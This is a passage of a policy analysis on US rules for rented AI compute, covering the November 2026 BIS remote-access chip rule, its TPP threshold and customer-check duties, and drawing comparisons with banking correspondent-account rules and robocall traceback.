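The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Akin expected Commerce to issue a final rule that would bind providers and their foreign resellers, but Commerce does not appear to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. An automated tracker of Federal Register documents shows no final rule for the proposal. Neither source is an official statement that Commerce has abandoned the proposal.

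Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 removed much of the reason to finalize the proposed rule. Commerce had relied on that order for both the training reports and the requirement that foreign resellers check their customers. Trump's 2021 order still supported identity checks by American providers, and its reference to sub-lessees might have been enough to keep some of the reseller provisions.

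## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished its 2024 proposal, but in November 2026 it addressed rented compute again, this time through export law. BIS, its export-control bureau, released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, and the rule took effect when it was published on November 19. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency considers comments, which in this case are due by January 19, 2027. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions on American technology.

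Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule applies to chips subject to US export regulations, so it can cover a British neocloud in Norway or an Indonesian telecoms company if they use such chips. It works mainly by requiring chip sellers to find out who will rent the chips.

### What needs a licence

In October 2023, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips shipped to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in National Law Review, explains that the rule did not specify whether this covered chips in a third country that a Chinese company would only rent. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies might need a licence if they knew that chips would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as National Law Review reported at the time. BIS also expected chip sellers to look more closely at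 cloud companies when there were warning signs. Ordinary commercial rentals, such as those of Spring and INF Tech, appeared to remain lawful.

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations covers them directly. A company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS considers each application on its merits.

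Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's computing power used in export controls. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. National Law Review estimated how much hardware would exceed the threshold.

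| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200-class chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300-class chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The 2,304 B200s that Spring rents in Norway total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold. INF Tech's racks in Indonesia have the same total. An order of 1,000 B300s, which an American dealer described as ordinary, would total 54 million TPP.

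The rule exempts one type of work. A data centre can provide any amount of compute to restricted companies if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or filters products and content for users, and if the chip seller files a report with BIS. ByteDance could presumably qualify for a cluster used only to choose TikTok videos. Spring's known products, a coding tool and an AI assistant, would not qualify because they generate new content.

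### What the threshold measures

A Chinese developer that rented 758 H100s for 90 days would have about 1.64 million GPU-hours. At 35% of peak, each GPU-hour yields about 1.25×10^18 operations, for a total of about 2×10^24. This is a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25 and a fiftieth of 10^26. The developer would need more than 14 months to reach 10^25 and about 12 years to reach 10^26.

The threshold therefore measures access to compute rather than training. A customer who leaves the chips idle counts the same as one who trains a model on them constantly. The threshold also has no time component, so 758 H100s for a week would appear to count the same as 758 for a year. An authority can estimate how many operations a cluster could have performed by dividing its TPP by 16, which gives trillions of operations a second at 16-bit precision, and multiplying by the length of the rental and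 an assumed share of peak. For the 83 million TPP at Glomfjord, 90 days at 35% of peak comes to about 1.4×10^25 operations, enough for a training run above the European threshold. The conversion is less reliable for a B300, whose higher TPP probably reflects its speed in a lower-precision number format.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts TPP across all the restricted companies with access to a data centre, rather than for each customer separately. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s from the same operator, they would together exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a very large model.

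BIS anticipated that operators might divide a customer's chips between sites, so the count covers "linked data centres" as well as single ones. Linked data centres are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system, whether the link is physical or digital. An operator that ran 400 of a Chinese customer's H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia as a single cloud would have to count all 800.

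The count still excludes chips in data centres that are not linked. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and each would provide only about 11 million TPP. Together the 7,000 chips could complete 10^25 operations in about seven weeks. Slow connections would make it hard to use them all for one training run, but the developer could give each site a different stage of the work. If the developer connected the sites itself for a single run, they might become linked data centres under the definition, but the operators and chip sellers probably would not know.

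### The customer checks that a chip seller must obtain

Chip sellers have long had to ask questions when they see signs that a buyer might divert the goods. Note 3 to section 744.24 requires them to ask earlier. A seller that wants to show it had no knowledge of a restricted use must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

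If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use unless the seller resolves its doubts before shipping. Operators with careless records will therefore find it hard to buy chips, just like those with something to hide. This goes further than the 2024 proposal, which required a provider to act when it received evidence that a reseller was failing to do its checks.

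The ownership test is also more useful for a cross-check than the one in the 2024 proposal, which might have left ByteDance out of Spring's file. The new rule requires the seller to ask about corporate owners at every level. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the wording seems to cover control as well as ownership. BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", a concern that fits Megaspeed, which has past ties to 7Road. But control is harder to establish than a shareholding, so two sellers could record different parents for the same customer, and an authority could not then match their records automatically.

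The check does not have to include GPU-hours. In practice, a seller can't tell whether the threshold applies without also asking how many chips each restricted customer will have, so a careful seller's file should contain the customers' names, their owners and the capacity each has reserved. The file would record the capacity planned at the time of sale. Note 3 does not require the seller to check later how much of it each customer used.

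### Access through someone else

Section 744.24 covers access given "to or for" a restricted company. In the preamble, which explains the rule's purpose, BIS interprets "for" to include renting to an unrestricted customer that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in their training, or provides models to it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the same interpretation. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, in National Law Review, adds that access through an intermediary also counts.

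This closes two gaps in the customer records of neoclouds and marketplaces, at least on paper. A Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold by renting through a reseller in Singapore or by paying a contractor there to train its model. But the rule covers more than the check that is supposed to support it.

| Who rents from the data centre | Who the trainer is | Does the capacity count towards 12 million TPP? | Would ownership checks on the data centre's customers reveal the trainer? |
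|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer | The same company | Yes | Yes |
| Its subsidiary in Singapore | The subsidiary or another company in the group | Yes | They would reveal the group |
| An independent reseller in Singapore | A Chinese developer | Yes | No, unless the data centre asks for the reseller's customers |
| An independent contractor in Singapore | The contractor's Chinese client | Yes | No, unless the data centre asks whom the work is for |
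| An American developer | The same company | No, unless it trains models for a restricted company | Yes, but nobody has to report it |

In the third and fourth rows, the operator could answer all of the chip seller's questions truthfully. The reseller or contractor has no Chinese owner, so the ownership check finds nothing. A seller that stops there may still be at risk, because "knowledge" here, as in the 2024 proposal, includes awareness of a high probability. If a small Singaporean company with no AI products rents 2,000 GPUs, a prudent seller will ask what it wants them for. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns sellers that an address and a signed statement about use may no longer be enough, because intermediaries can obscure who ultimately receives the compute. Sellers may respond by requiring neoclouds to obtain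 customer lists from their resellers. That would add a flow-down duty to the look-through duty, but BIS has left companies to write the clause themselves.

Read literally, the preamble's words about providing models to a restricted company could have strange results. If a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and licenses the finished model to a Chinese bank, the developer's whole cluster might count as access for the bank, even though the bank never used a chip. BIS probably had in mind companies that act as fronts for Chinese developers, and the comment period gives it a chance to clarify this.

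### Chips that are already in place

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack. Otherwise, a licence at the time of sale would be of limited use, because the operator could change tenants the next day. The operator needs its own authorisation for the change. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. There is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, so Oracle's deal with Tencent in Southeast Asia would also need authorisation.

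Sellers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that it needs BIS's permission for a later change to a restricted use and must follow BIS's KYC guidance. This is a weak flow-down duty, because the seller does not have to put these terms in a contract or check later whether the recipient has complied.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* describes this as 90 days to prove that restricted companies have no access, but according to the law firms, an operator may keep a Chinese customer if BIS approves. The 90-day period applies to data centres providing a "significant" volume of compute, which BIS did not define. A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that anything above 12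 million TPP is significant, in which case Nscale would need a licence to keep serving Spring.

WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and has not changed its tenants may not have made any new transfer. The stated penalty is also indirect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators that continue without a licence would face future export restrictions. That is a serious threat to a neocloud that buys a new generation of chips every year, but much less so to one that already owns all the chips it plans to rent out.

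### The 50 percent test

In the new preamble, BIS also interprets the 2023 control in section 744.23 on chips exported "for an entity" with a restricted parent. It claims that this control has always covered chips for a data centre if a restricted company bought them, even indirectly, or was their main remote user, meaning it used more than 50 percent of the data centre's total compute. Companies that broke the rule under this interpretation should report themselves to BIS.

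The two tests catch different data centres. A site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese developer exceeds the 50 percent limit, but provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to the same developer is well under the 50 percent limit, but exceeds the new threshold because it provides about 32 million TPP. In the wording Holland & Knight quote, the 50 percent test applies to a single restricted company, so it would not catch two unrelated Chinese customers with 30% each, although the new threshold would add their chips together.

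BIS did not explain how to measure total compute. An operator could count the chips a customer reserved, the hours it used or the operations it performed, either at one building or across the whole company. The choice could determine whether Nscale's Glomfjord site complies. Spring provided most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Spring's share of the site's compute is not public, and nobody has reported that BIS considers Nscale to be in breach. INF Tech is a clearer example, since Indosat reportedly bought the racks only after INF Tech had agreed to rent them.

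The self-disclosures could be useful as a cross-check. An operator would have to give BIS figures on actual use, possibly for several years, to show that a Chinese customer used less than half of its compute. BIS has not said that it would use these figures for anything except export enforcement.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The dispute is about whether export law covers renting out chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a GPU receives none of them. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which said that computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider sends the user nothing. Cloud companies had relied on that advice for years.

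BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that the Senate had not approved it by late November. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broader control over cloud services and could expose them to legal action.

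BIS has a reasonable answer for much of the rule. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and section 744.24 restricts the shipment of chips, which BIS plainly can regulate. Export law already allows BIS to refuse a shipment because of what the buyer intends to do with it. The earlier advice also concerned a different transaction. It dealt with whether a cloud company exports something to the person who rents its server, while the 2023 control deals with whether a chip seller may ship chips to the cloud company.

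The argument is strongest when a seller knows before shipment that a Chinese company will rent the chips. It is weaker when the operator bought them lawfully and later changes tenants, because the chips stay where they are and BIS has to call the new lease a transfer. The claim that the 50 percent test has applied since 2023 seems the hardest to defend, because so many companies and officials acted as though it didn't. National Law Review mocks BIS for insisting that a new requirement had existed all along.

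The outcome matters for record-keeping. If a court accepted BIS's power over shipments but not over later leases, sellers would still have to obtain customer checks before a sale, but operators could then take new tenants without telling anyone.

In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split between agencies. BIS can still revise the rule after reading the comments.

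### What reaches the government

Companies keep most of the information that the rule creates. BIS can ask a chip seller for the customer checks on a particular data centre, but the seller does not file them routinely. BIS gets regular reports only under a separate part of the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

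Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report under section 743.10, due on the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product with its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. If Microsoft shipped 10,000 B300s to its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would learn of it within weeks from a report naming Microsoft as the ultimate parent.

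| Record | Who holds it | What it would add to a cross-check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks under Note 3 | Operator and chip seller, and BIS if it asks | Customers and their owners | Hours used, and customers of resellers |
| Licence application | BIS | Presumably the restricted customer and the planned capacity | Actual use |
| Monthly report under section 743.10 | BIS | Number and type of chips, buyer's ultimate parent | Who rents the chips, and for how long |
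| Report on a recommender system | BIS | The declared purpose of a cluster | Clusters used for generative AI |

The monthly reports would give an authority a good inventory of American companies' chips in five countries, but it would be harder to connect the reports to a training run. It is unclear whether a tenant counts as an "additional end user". The published list of contents also does not include serial numbers, which would link a shipment to the operator's logs, so an authority would have to make that link using the parties' own order numbers.

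BIS asks for more information about remote users in its January 2026 conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. Under these conditions, set out in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must run KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Malaysia may soon hold useful records too. Its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Combined with BIS's figures, these records could show whether the chips a company shipped to Malaysia are running, but not who is using them.

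The rule's biggest gap for cross-checking is compute in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to shipments to and within foreign countries. A chip in a Texas data centre has not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover compute rented from it. ByteDance could in principle rent 10,000 GPUs there without anyone needing a licence under this section. The 2024 proposal would have covered these rentals. Without it, Chinese developers now face closer checks when they rent in Malaysia than in the United States.

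The rule does not cover American developers, wherever the chips are. If OpenAI trained a model on 100,000 GPUs in Norway, the chip seller would have to make sure that the data centre had checked its customers, and OpenAI's name might appear in the seller's file. The file's purpose would be to show that OpenAI had no Chinese parent. The rule gives California and the European Union, whose laws apply to OpenAI's largest models, no right to see the file.

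### Sellers' own conditions

Nvidia began to limit its customers' Chinese business before BIS acted. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Nvidia told them in the summer of 2026 to reserve at least 51% for non-Chinese customers, although the Financial Times did not report this until November 3. Sources disagree about what the 51% applies to. TechRadar says revenue and The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says services, while Singh, citing CNBC, describes a limit on renting out more than half of a customer's GPUs.

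The choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose a neocloud rents 450 GPUs to Chinese customers at $4 an hour, because they have fewer alternatives, and 550 to others at $3. The Chinese customers have 45% of the GPUs but provide 52% of the revenue. An instruction given only by word of mouth lets each neocloud choose the measure that suits it.

The limit is close to BIS's 50 percent test, which may mean that Nvidia's lawyers had already considered how the 2023 control might apply to rentals. It is stricter in one respect because it counts all Chinese customers together. One Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times that it would be hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, which encouraged Chinese companies to lease from the operators that remained.

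After the rule took effect, some sellers reportedly went further than it requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that companies selling Nvidia chips will not supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. The rule allows a data centre to provide up to 12 million TPP without a licence, provided that no Chinese company uses most of its compute. A total ban is easier to administer because the seller doesn't have to add up anyone's TPP or decide which sites are linked.

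Dell and Supermicro also told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was temporarily blocking their server orders from shipping, according to a Financial Times report that Leon cites via Reuters. None of the companies immediately commented. The pause affects even buyers with no Chinese customers, and presumably gives sellers time to work out what information they need to collect.

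Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. The requirement may have as much to do with scarce chips as with export controls, since Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. But if the report is right, Nvidia will be able to see which developers have accounts with several neoclouds, which no single neocloud can see. It could have spotted the developer in the two-reseller example if it had received both resellers' customer lists. The lists describe expected demand, though, and a customer that orders 5,000 GPUs may use half of them. If a customer is itself a hyperscaler, as Google is for CoreWeave,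 the list would still not show the hyperscaler's own customers.

These conditions have already caused chips to change hands. Stan reports that thousands of B300s, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese tenants, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect. Stan also reports that Asian operators are looking for American customers and that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. Each resale leaves the original seller's records out of date. A neocloud that sells its servers to another operator abroad becomes a chip seller under section 744.24 and has to obtain the buyer's customer checks.

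The total ban also gives neoclouds a reason to conceal small Chinese accounts. Under the rule, an operator with thousands of customers can safely disclose that it rents 200 H100s to a start-up in Shenzhen. If its supplier would cut it off for disclosing this, it may prefer to send the start-up to a reseller in Singapore, whose name on the customer list would not arouse suspicion.

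## Duties along chains of intermediaries in banking and telephone networks

Banks and telephone companies had customers hidden behind intermediaries long before cloud companies did. A foreign bank can let other banks send payments through its account at a New York bank, which may never learn who they are. An illegal recorded call can pass through five telephone companies, and only the first deals with the caller. US regulators have had rules on both for years, which gives some evidence of how such rules work and where they fail.

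### Banks that use another bank's account

A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars usually opens a correspondent account at a US bank. If it lets its own client banks use that account, supervisors call their use "nested". For example, a small bank in Ghana might send dollars through a South African bank's account in New York. The US bank has a contract only with the South African bank, much as CoreWeave has one with Google. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners, notes that smaller banks may depend on such arrangements to reach the international financial system. (The BSA here is the Bank Secrecy Act, not the software association.)

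A US bank has to assess the money-laundering risk of each foreign client. It considers the markets the client serves, the purpose of the account, the quality of supervision in the client's home country, and the client's record. It must also review the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what it expected, though it need not examine every payment. Unusually high volumes, or payments involving countries where the client has no known business, may be signs that other banks are using the account.

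US banks have no general duty to investigate a foreign bank's customers. They have to check whether other foreign banks use its account only if it has an offshore licence, or a licence from a country that the US Treasury, or an international body with US agreement, has singled out over money laundering. They must then take reasonable steps to find any such users and, where appropriate, identify them. If such a bank's shares don't trade publicly, the US bank must also identify everyone who owns at least 10% of any class of them, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal set its ownership test at 25%. A US bank that can't complete its checks needs procedures for deciding when to refuse the account, suspend payments, report its suspicions or close the account.

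Even this stricter duty normally extends only to the next bank. If the same duty applied to compute, an American chip owner would learn that its Singaporean reseller sells to a Malaysian reseller, which the 2024 proposal left unclear, but not who the Malaysian company's customer is.

Banks face a tougher requirement for "payable-through" accounts, in which a foreign bank's customers can directly use its account at a US bank. If the foreign bank is in one of the high-risk groups, the US bank must seek the identity of anyone who can direct payments, and the source and real owner of the money. Much GPU resale works similarly, because the reseller's customer logs in to the chip owner's machines. A compute rule modelled on payable-through accounts would therefore fit such resale better than one modelled on ordinary nested accounts.

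The banking rule's due-diligence duty covers only regular relationships, so an isolated transaction does not trigger it. This limit would also work badly for compute, because a developer could buy all the compute for a large model in one isolated order.

### Names that travel with a payment

A separate US rule, usually called the travel rule, requires a bank that sends a payment of $3,000 or more to include the sender's name, address and account number in the payment message, along with the amount, the date and the recipient's bank. It must also include the recipient's name, address and account number if it has them. Each intermediary bank passes on the information it received. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends a threshold of no more than $1,000 for cross-border payments.

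The rule puts a copy of the sender's name in several banks' files, and US banks must keep those records for five years. If the first bank closes or refuses to cooperate, an investigator can still get the name from the next one. But the banks in the middle have no direct dealings with the sender and can't easily check the name. They only have to pass on what they received, so a blank or misleading entry at the start can be passed to every later bank. The named sender may also be a subsidiary. If Spring had paid Nscale by bank transfer, the message would have named Spring, and the rule would not have required it to mention ByteDance.

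### What the banking duties achieve and cost

Danske Bank's Estonian branch sent about $160 billion through US banks for customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. When Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022, it admitted misleading the US banks about those customers and its own controls. The US banks' due-diligence questions did not stop the money, but they led Danske to give answers that prosecutors could later prove false. A compute rule might work similarly, deterring companies that fear prosecution but having less effect on those beyond prosecutors' reach.

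Banks can also comply by dropping clients that are expensive to check. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as payments grew. The US Treasury concluded in a 2023 review that profitability was the main factor. But compliance costs reduce profits, and a small bank in a risky country may not bring in enough business to cover them. The $40.7 billion that Egan and Heim cite covers all financial-crime rules, and there is no separate figure for the cost of checking nested accounts.

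A bank that loses its US account may start using another bank's, which makes the chain longer and the customer harder to identify. The same could happen with small compute resellers. If a hyperscaler decided that a reseller buying $2 million of GPU time a year was not worth the paperwork, the reseller could buy from a larger reseller instead, and the hyperscaler would know even less about the final user. Some chip sellers reportedly already avoid the paperwork in a similar way, by refusing to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers.

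### How a robocall reaches a phone

Robocalls, which play a recorded message, are often illegal in the United States without the recipient's consent. The caller buys service from an originating provider, which may be reselling a larger company's service. That provider hands the call to an intermediate carrier, which may hand it to another, until it reaches the recipient's phone company. A call from abroad enters the country through a gateway provider. The caller ID number may be false, and the recipient's phone company knows only which carrier gave it the call.

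Telephone companies find the source of a suspect call through a process they call traceback. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), which the trade association USTelecom leads, coordinates the work under the supervision of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The group asks the last company that handled the call which carrier it came from, asks that carrier the same question, and continues until it reaches the company whose customer made the call.

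Each company has 24 hours to answer. The FCC's *Mobile Virtual Network Operators (MVNOs) Must File Certifications and Robocall Mitigation Plans* (2026) reminds companies that resell mobile service that the deadline applies to them too, and notes that resellers with end users are often best placed to identify the source of illegal calls. Under a 2023 FCC rule, if the FCC notifies a company about illegal calls that it only carried, the company must also name the upstream provider that passed it the calls.

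Federal regulations (eCFR) also require US companies to know their customers and take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that their direct upstream providers aren't sending them large volumes of illegal calls. This duty reaches one company up the chain. The FCC combines it with a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every provider must describe its customer checks and promise to answer traces within 24 hours. Other companies may not accept calls directly from an unregistered provider, including a foreign provider whose calls show US numbers. The FCC can therefore tell American companies to stop taking a foreign company's calls, without needing to collect a fine from that company.

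In May 2026 the FCC proposed more specific duties for companies to know their upstream providers (FCC, 2026). A company would have to check that an upstream provider's entry in the register was complete (Mondaq, *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*, 2026). A related proposal would set a minimum fine of $2,500 per call for failing to check customers properly.

### How well traceback works

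The Traceback Group traced slightly fewer robocalls in 2024 than in 2023, but the total number of suspect calls it traced rose to 5,014 because it traced 1,408 live scam calls, up from 607.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Average hops between companies | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
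| Providers that ignored at least three requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces after which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Legal demands and subpoenas to the group | 198 | 330 |

Bad calls have fallen from their peak, but it is hard to tell how much traceback contributed. Bercu (2025), who runs the Traceback Group, told Congress that complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls were down more than 77% from 2018, and that scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 level. Companies also introduced call blocking and caller authentication during this time. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, a fiercely critical trade article, cites another agency's figures, in which robocall complaints doubled between December 2024 and September 2025.

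Commsrisk cites Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator at AT&T and T-Mobile, who found 49 providers that had each received more than five requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85% of them. The FCC took two years on average to remove 31 of these providers from the register, and the other 18 were still there. Walker wants the FCC to do more, but his count comes from the Traceback Group's published reports.

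Enforcement has since become more frequent. The FCC (2025) removed more than 1,200 providers with deficient filings in August 2025 and another 12 the next month for ignoring traces. On November 13, 2026, it gave companies two days to stop accepting calls from eight more, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Even a straightforward case can take months. The provider SK Teleco had promised in the register to answer within 24 hours but didn't, the FCC (2026) reported. The FCC sent its first notice in December 2025 and removed the company in June 2026.

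Other traces end in a false or useless answer. The Traceback Group found impostors that had registered internet addresses resembling those of real telephone companies, and more carriers claiming they couldn't find the call in their systems. The group now holds the company that named such a provider responsible. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the originating provider said someone had hacked its customer's account. The register can also contain worthless filings. According to Walker, one provider submitted a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its plan for preventing robocalls.

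Traceback records are also weak on location, because providers declare their own country. According to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by the telecoms software company TransNexus, fewer than 10% of traces in 2025 ended abroad, compared with about half in 2020. But traces in 2025 also found at least 30 new providers a month, most of which said they were American, so some of the decline may reflect foreign operators registering in the United States.

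### Signatures that travel with a call

Telephone companies have a rough equivalent of the banks' travel rule. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, a provider attaches a digital signature to a call. The signature identifies the company that vouches for the call and shows how confident that company is about the caller, but it does not name the caller.

An authentic signature on a phone call can certify false information. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary election, Lingo Telecom carried robocalls with an AI-generated voice and gave them the highest rating, which means that the provider knows the customer and that the customer may use the number shown. The number belonged to someone else, according to the FCC (2025). TransNexus reports that in 2025 some traced calls carried the signature of a company that had never handled them. The FCC has since required each provider to decide the rating itself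 and to sign with its own certificate, even if another company does the technical work.

Coverage is also uneven. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), which summarises a vendor's data, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. Use of an identifier on compute orders might be similarly uneven. Microsoft and Google could add a field to their ordering systems fairly easily, while a dealer that arranges one large GPU rental a year might leave it blank.

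### A trainer's identifier on every resale

In the earlier invented example, a developer rents 48 million GPU-hours from reseller A and 32 million from reseller B, both of which buy from the same chip owner. A compute version of the travel rule would put the identifier of the developer's ultimate parent on both orders. The chip owner would then know which parent company was behind all 80 million hours, although neither reseller would learn about the other.

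The main practical difficulty is that a reseller often leases GPUs before it has found a customer. A payment has a sender from the start, so the sender's name can go into the first message. If reseller A leased 22,000 GPUs in January and rented them to the developer in April, it could not name the trainer in its January order. It would have to send the chip owner an update when the developer arrived and another when the developer left, each listing the servers involved. A marketplace whose customers change every hour would have to send far too many updates.

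A minimum size would solve most of that problem. At $3 per H100-hour, $3,000, the banks' threshold, would buy about 1,000 H100-hours, or one eight-thousandth of the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations. A compute rule could start at 80,000 H100-hours per customer, or 1% of such a run, and exempt nearly all small rentals. The minimum would have to apply to each customer's total use, because a reseller could otherwise divide one sale into many small orders.

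A scheme like the telephone system's could keep the resellers' customer lists from the chip owner. A neutral body could give the developer a code, which A and B would put on their orders. The chip owner would see 80 million hours under one code, and only the neutral body could look up the developer's name. The code would hide the largest developers less well, because a chip owner could probably guess who needed 37,000 GPUs at once. Each reseller would also have to sign its entry, so that the neutral body would know which reseller to question if the code belonged to someone other than the customer.

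### A duty to name one's customer on request

A compute version of traceback would lead the authority from the chip owner to A and B, and from them to the developer. With a 24-hour deadline for each answer, this would take two days. The chip owner would learn that an authority was interested in its GPUs, but not who had used them.

Telephone traces can begin with a suspect call, often after someone complains. A training run has no recipient to complain about it, so a compute authority would need another trigger. It could trace every wholesale order above, say, 8 million H100-hours, which is enough for a run of 10^25 operations. Both resellers' orders would qualify. The authority could also ask the suppliers named in the developer's own report to confirm it, but that would not uncover a run the developer had left out.

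The two duties fail in different ways if reseller B causes problems.

| Situation | Identifier on every resale | Naming one's customer on request |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | The chip owner can attribute all 80 million hours to the developer | The authority can do so after asking |
| B is abroad and ignores the authority | The chip owner still has the identifier B supplied, but the documents that would confirm it are abroad | The authority can attribute 48 million hours, and the other 32 million stop at B |
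| B keeps no records | The chip owner's copy survives | B can't answer, and only the developer's records remain |
| B names a front company | The chip owner sees two unrelated customers | The authority sees the same, but can ask the front company whom it worked for |
| B leased the GPUs before it had a customer | The identifier is missing until B sends an update | No difference, if B recorded the later sale |

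If B refused to answer, the authority would know of only 6×10^25 operations by the developer, which would exceed the European threshold but not California's. The chip owner's records would still show 32 million hours with no identified trainer, and the authority could ask the developer whether it had used them.

The telephone rules would also let the authority make the chip owner stop supplying B. This power would be useful as a condition of doing business, because B would have a reason to register and cooperate before its first sale, but it may be too slow as a punishment. The FCC took six months to remove SK Teleco, which is long enough for two 90-day training runs. Cutting B off sooner would stop the developer's work on 40% of its GPUs and interrupt B's other customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

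### Why compute is different

Large compute contracts are few enough that an authority could trace every large GPU order, whereas the Traceback Group samples a few thousand calls to represent millions or billions. A reseller earning $96 million from 32 million GPU-hours can also afford to check its customer carefully. However, each failed trace matters more. Investigators who fail to trace one robocall can try another from the same campaign, but if reseller B's records are missing, no second copy of the run exists to trace.

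A payment or a phone call also follows a clear path from one company to the next, whereas a compute sale leaves separate orders, server assignments, usage logs and invoices, and no single message passes through the whole chain. A call trace ends when it reaches the caller, but an authority tracing compute would also need the hours, dates and chip types from every seller, and would still have to establish whether the customer was training a model.

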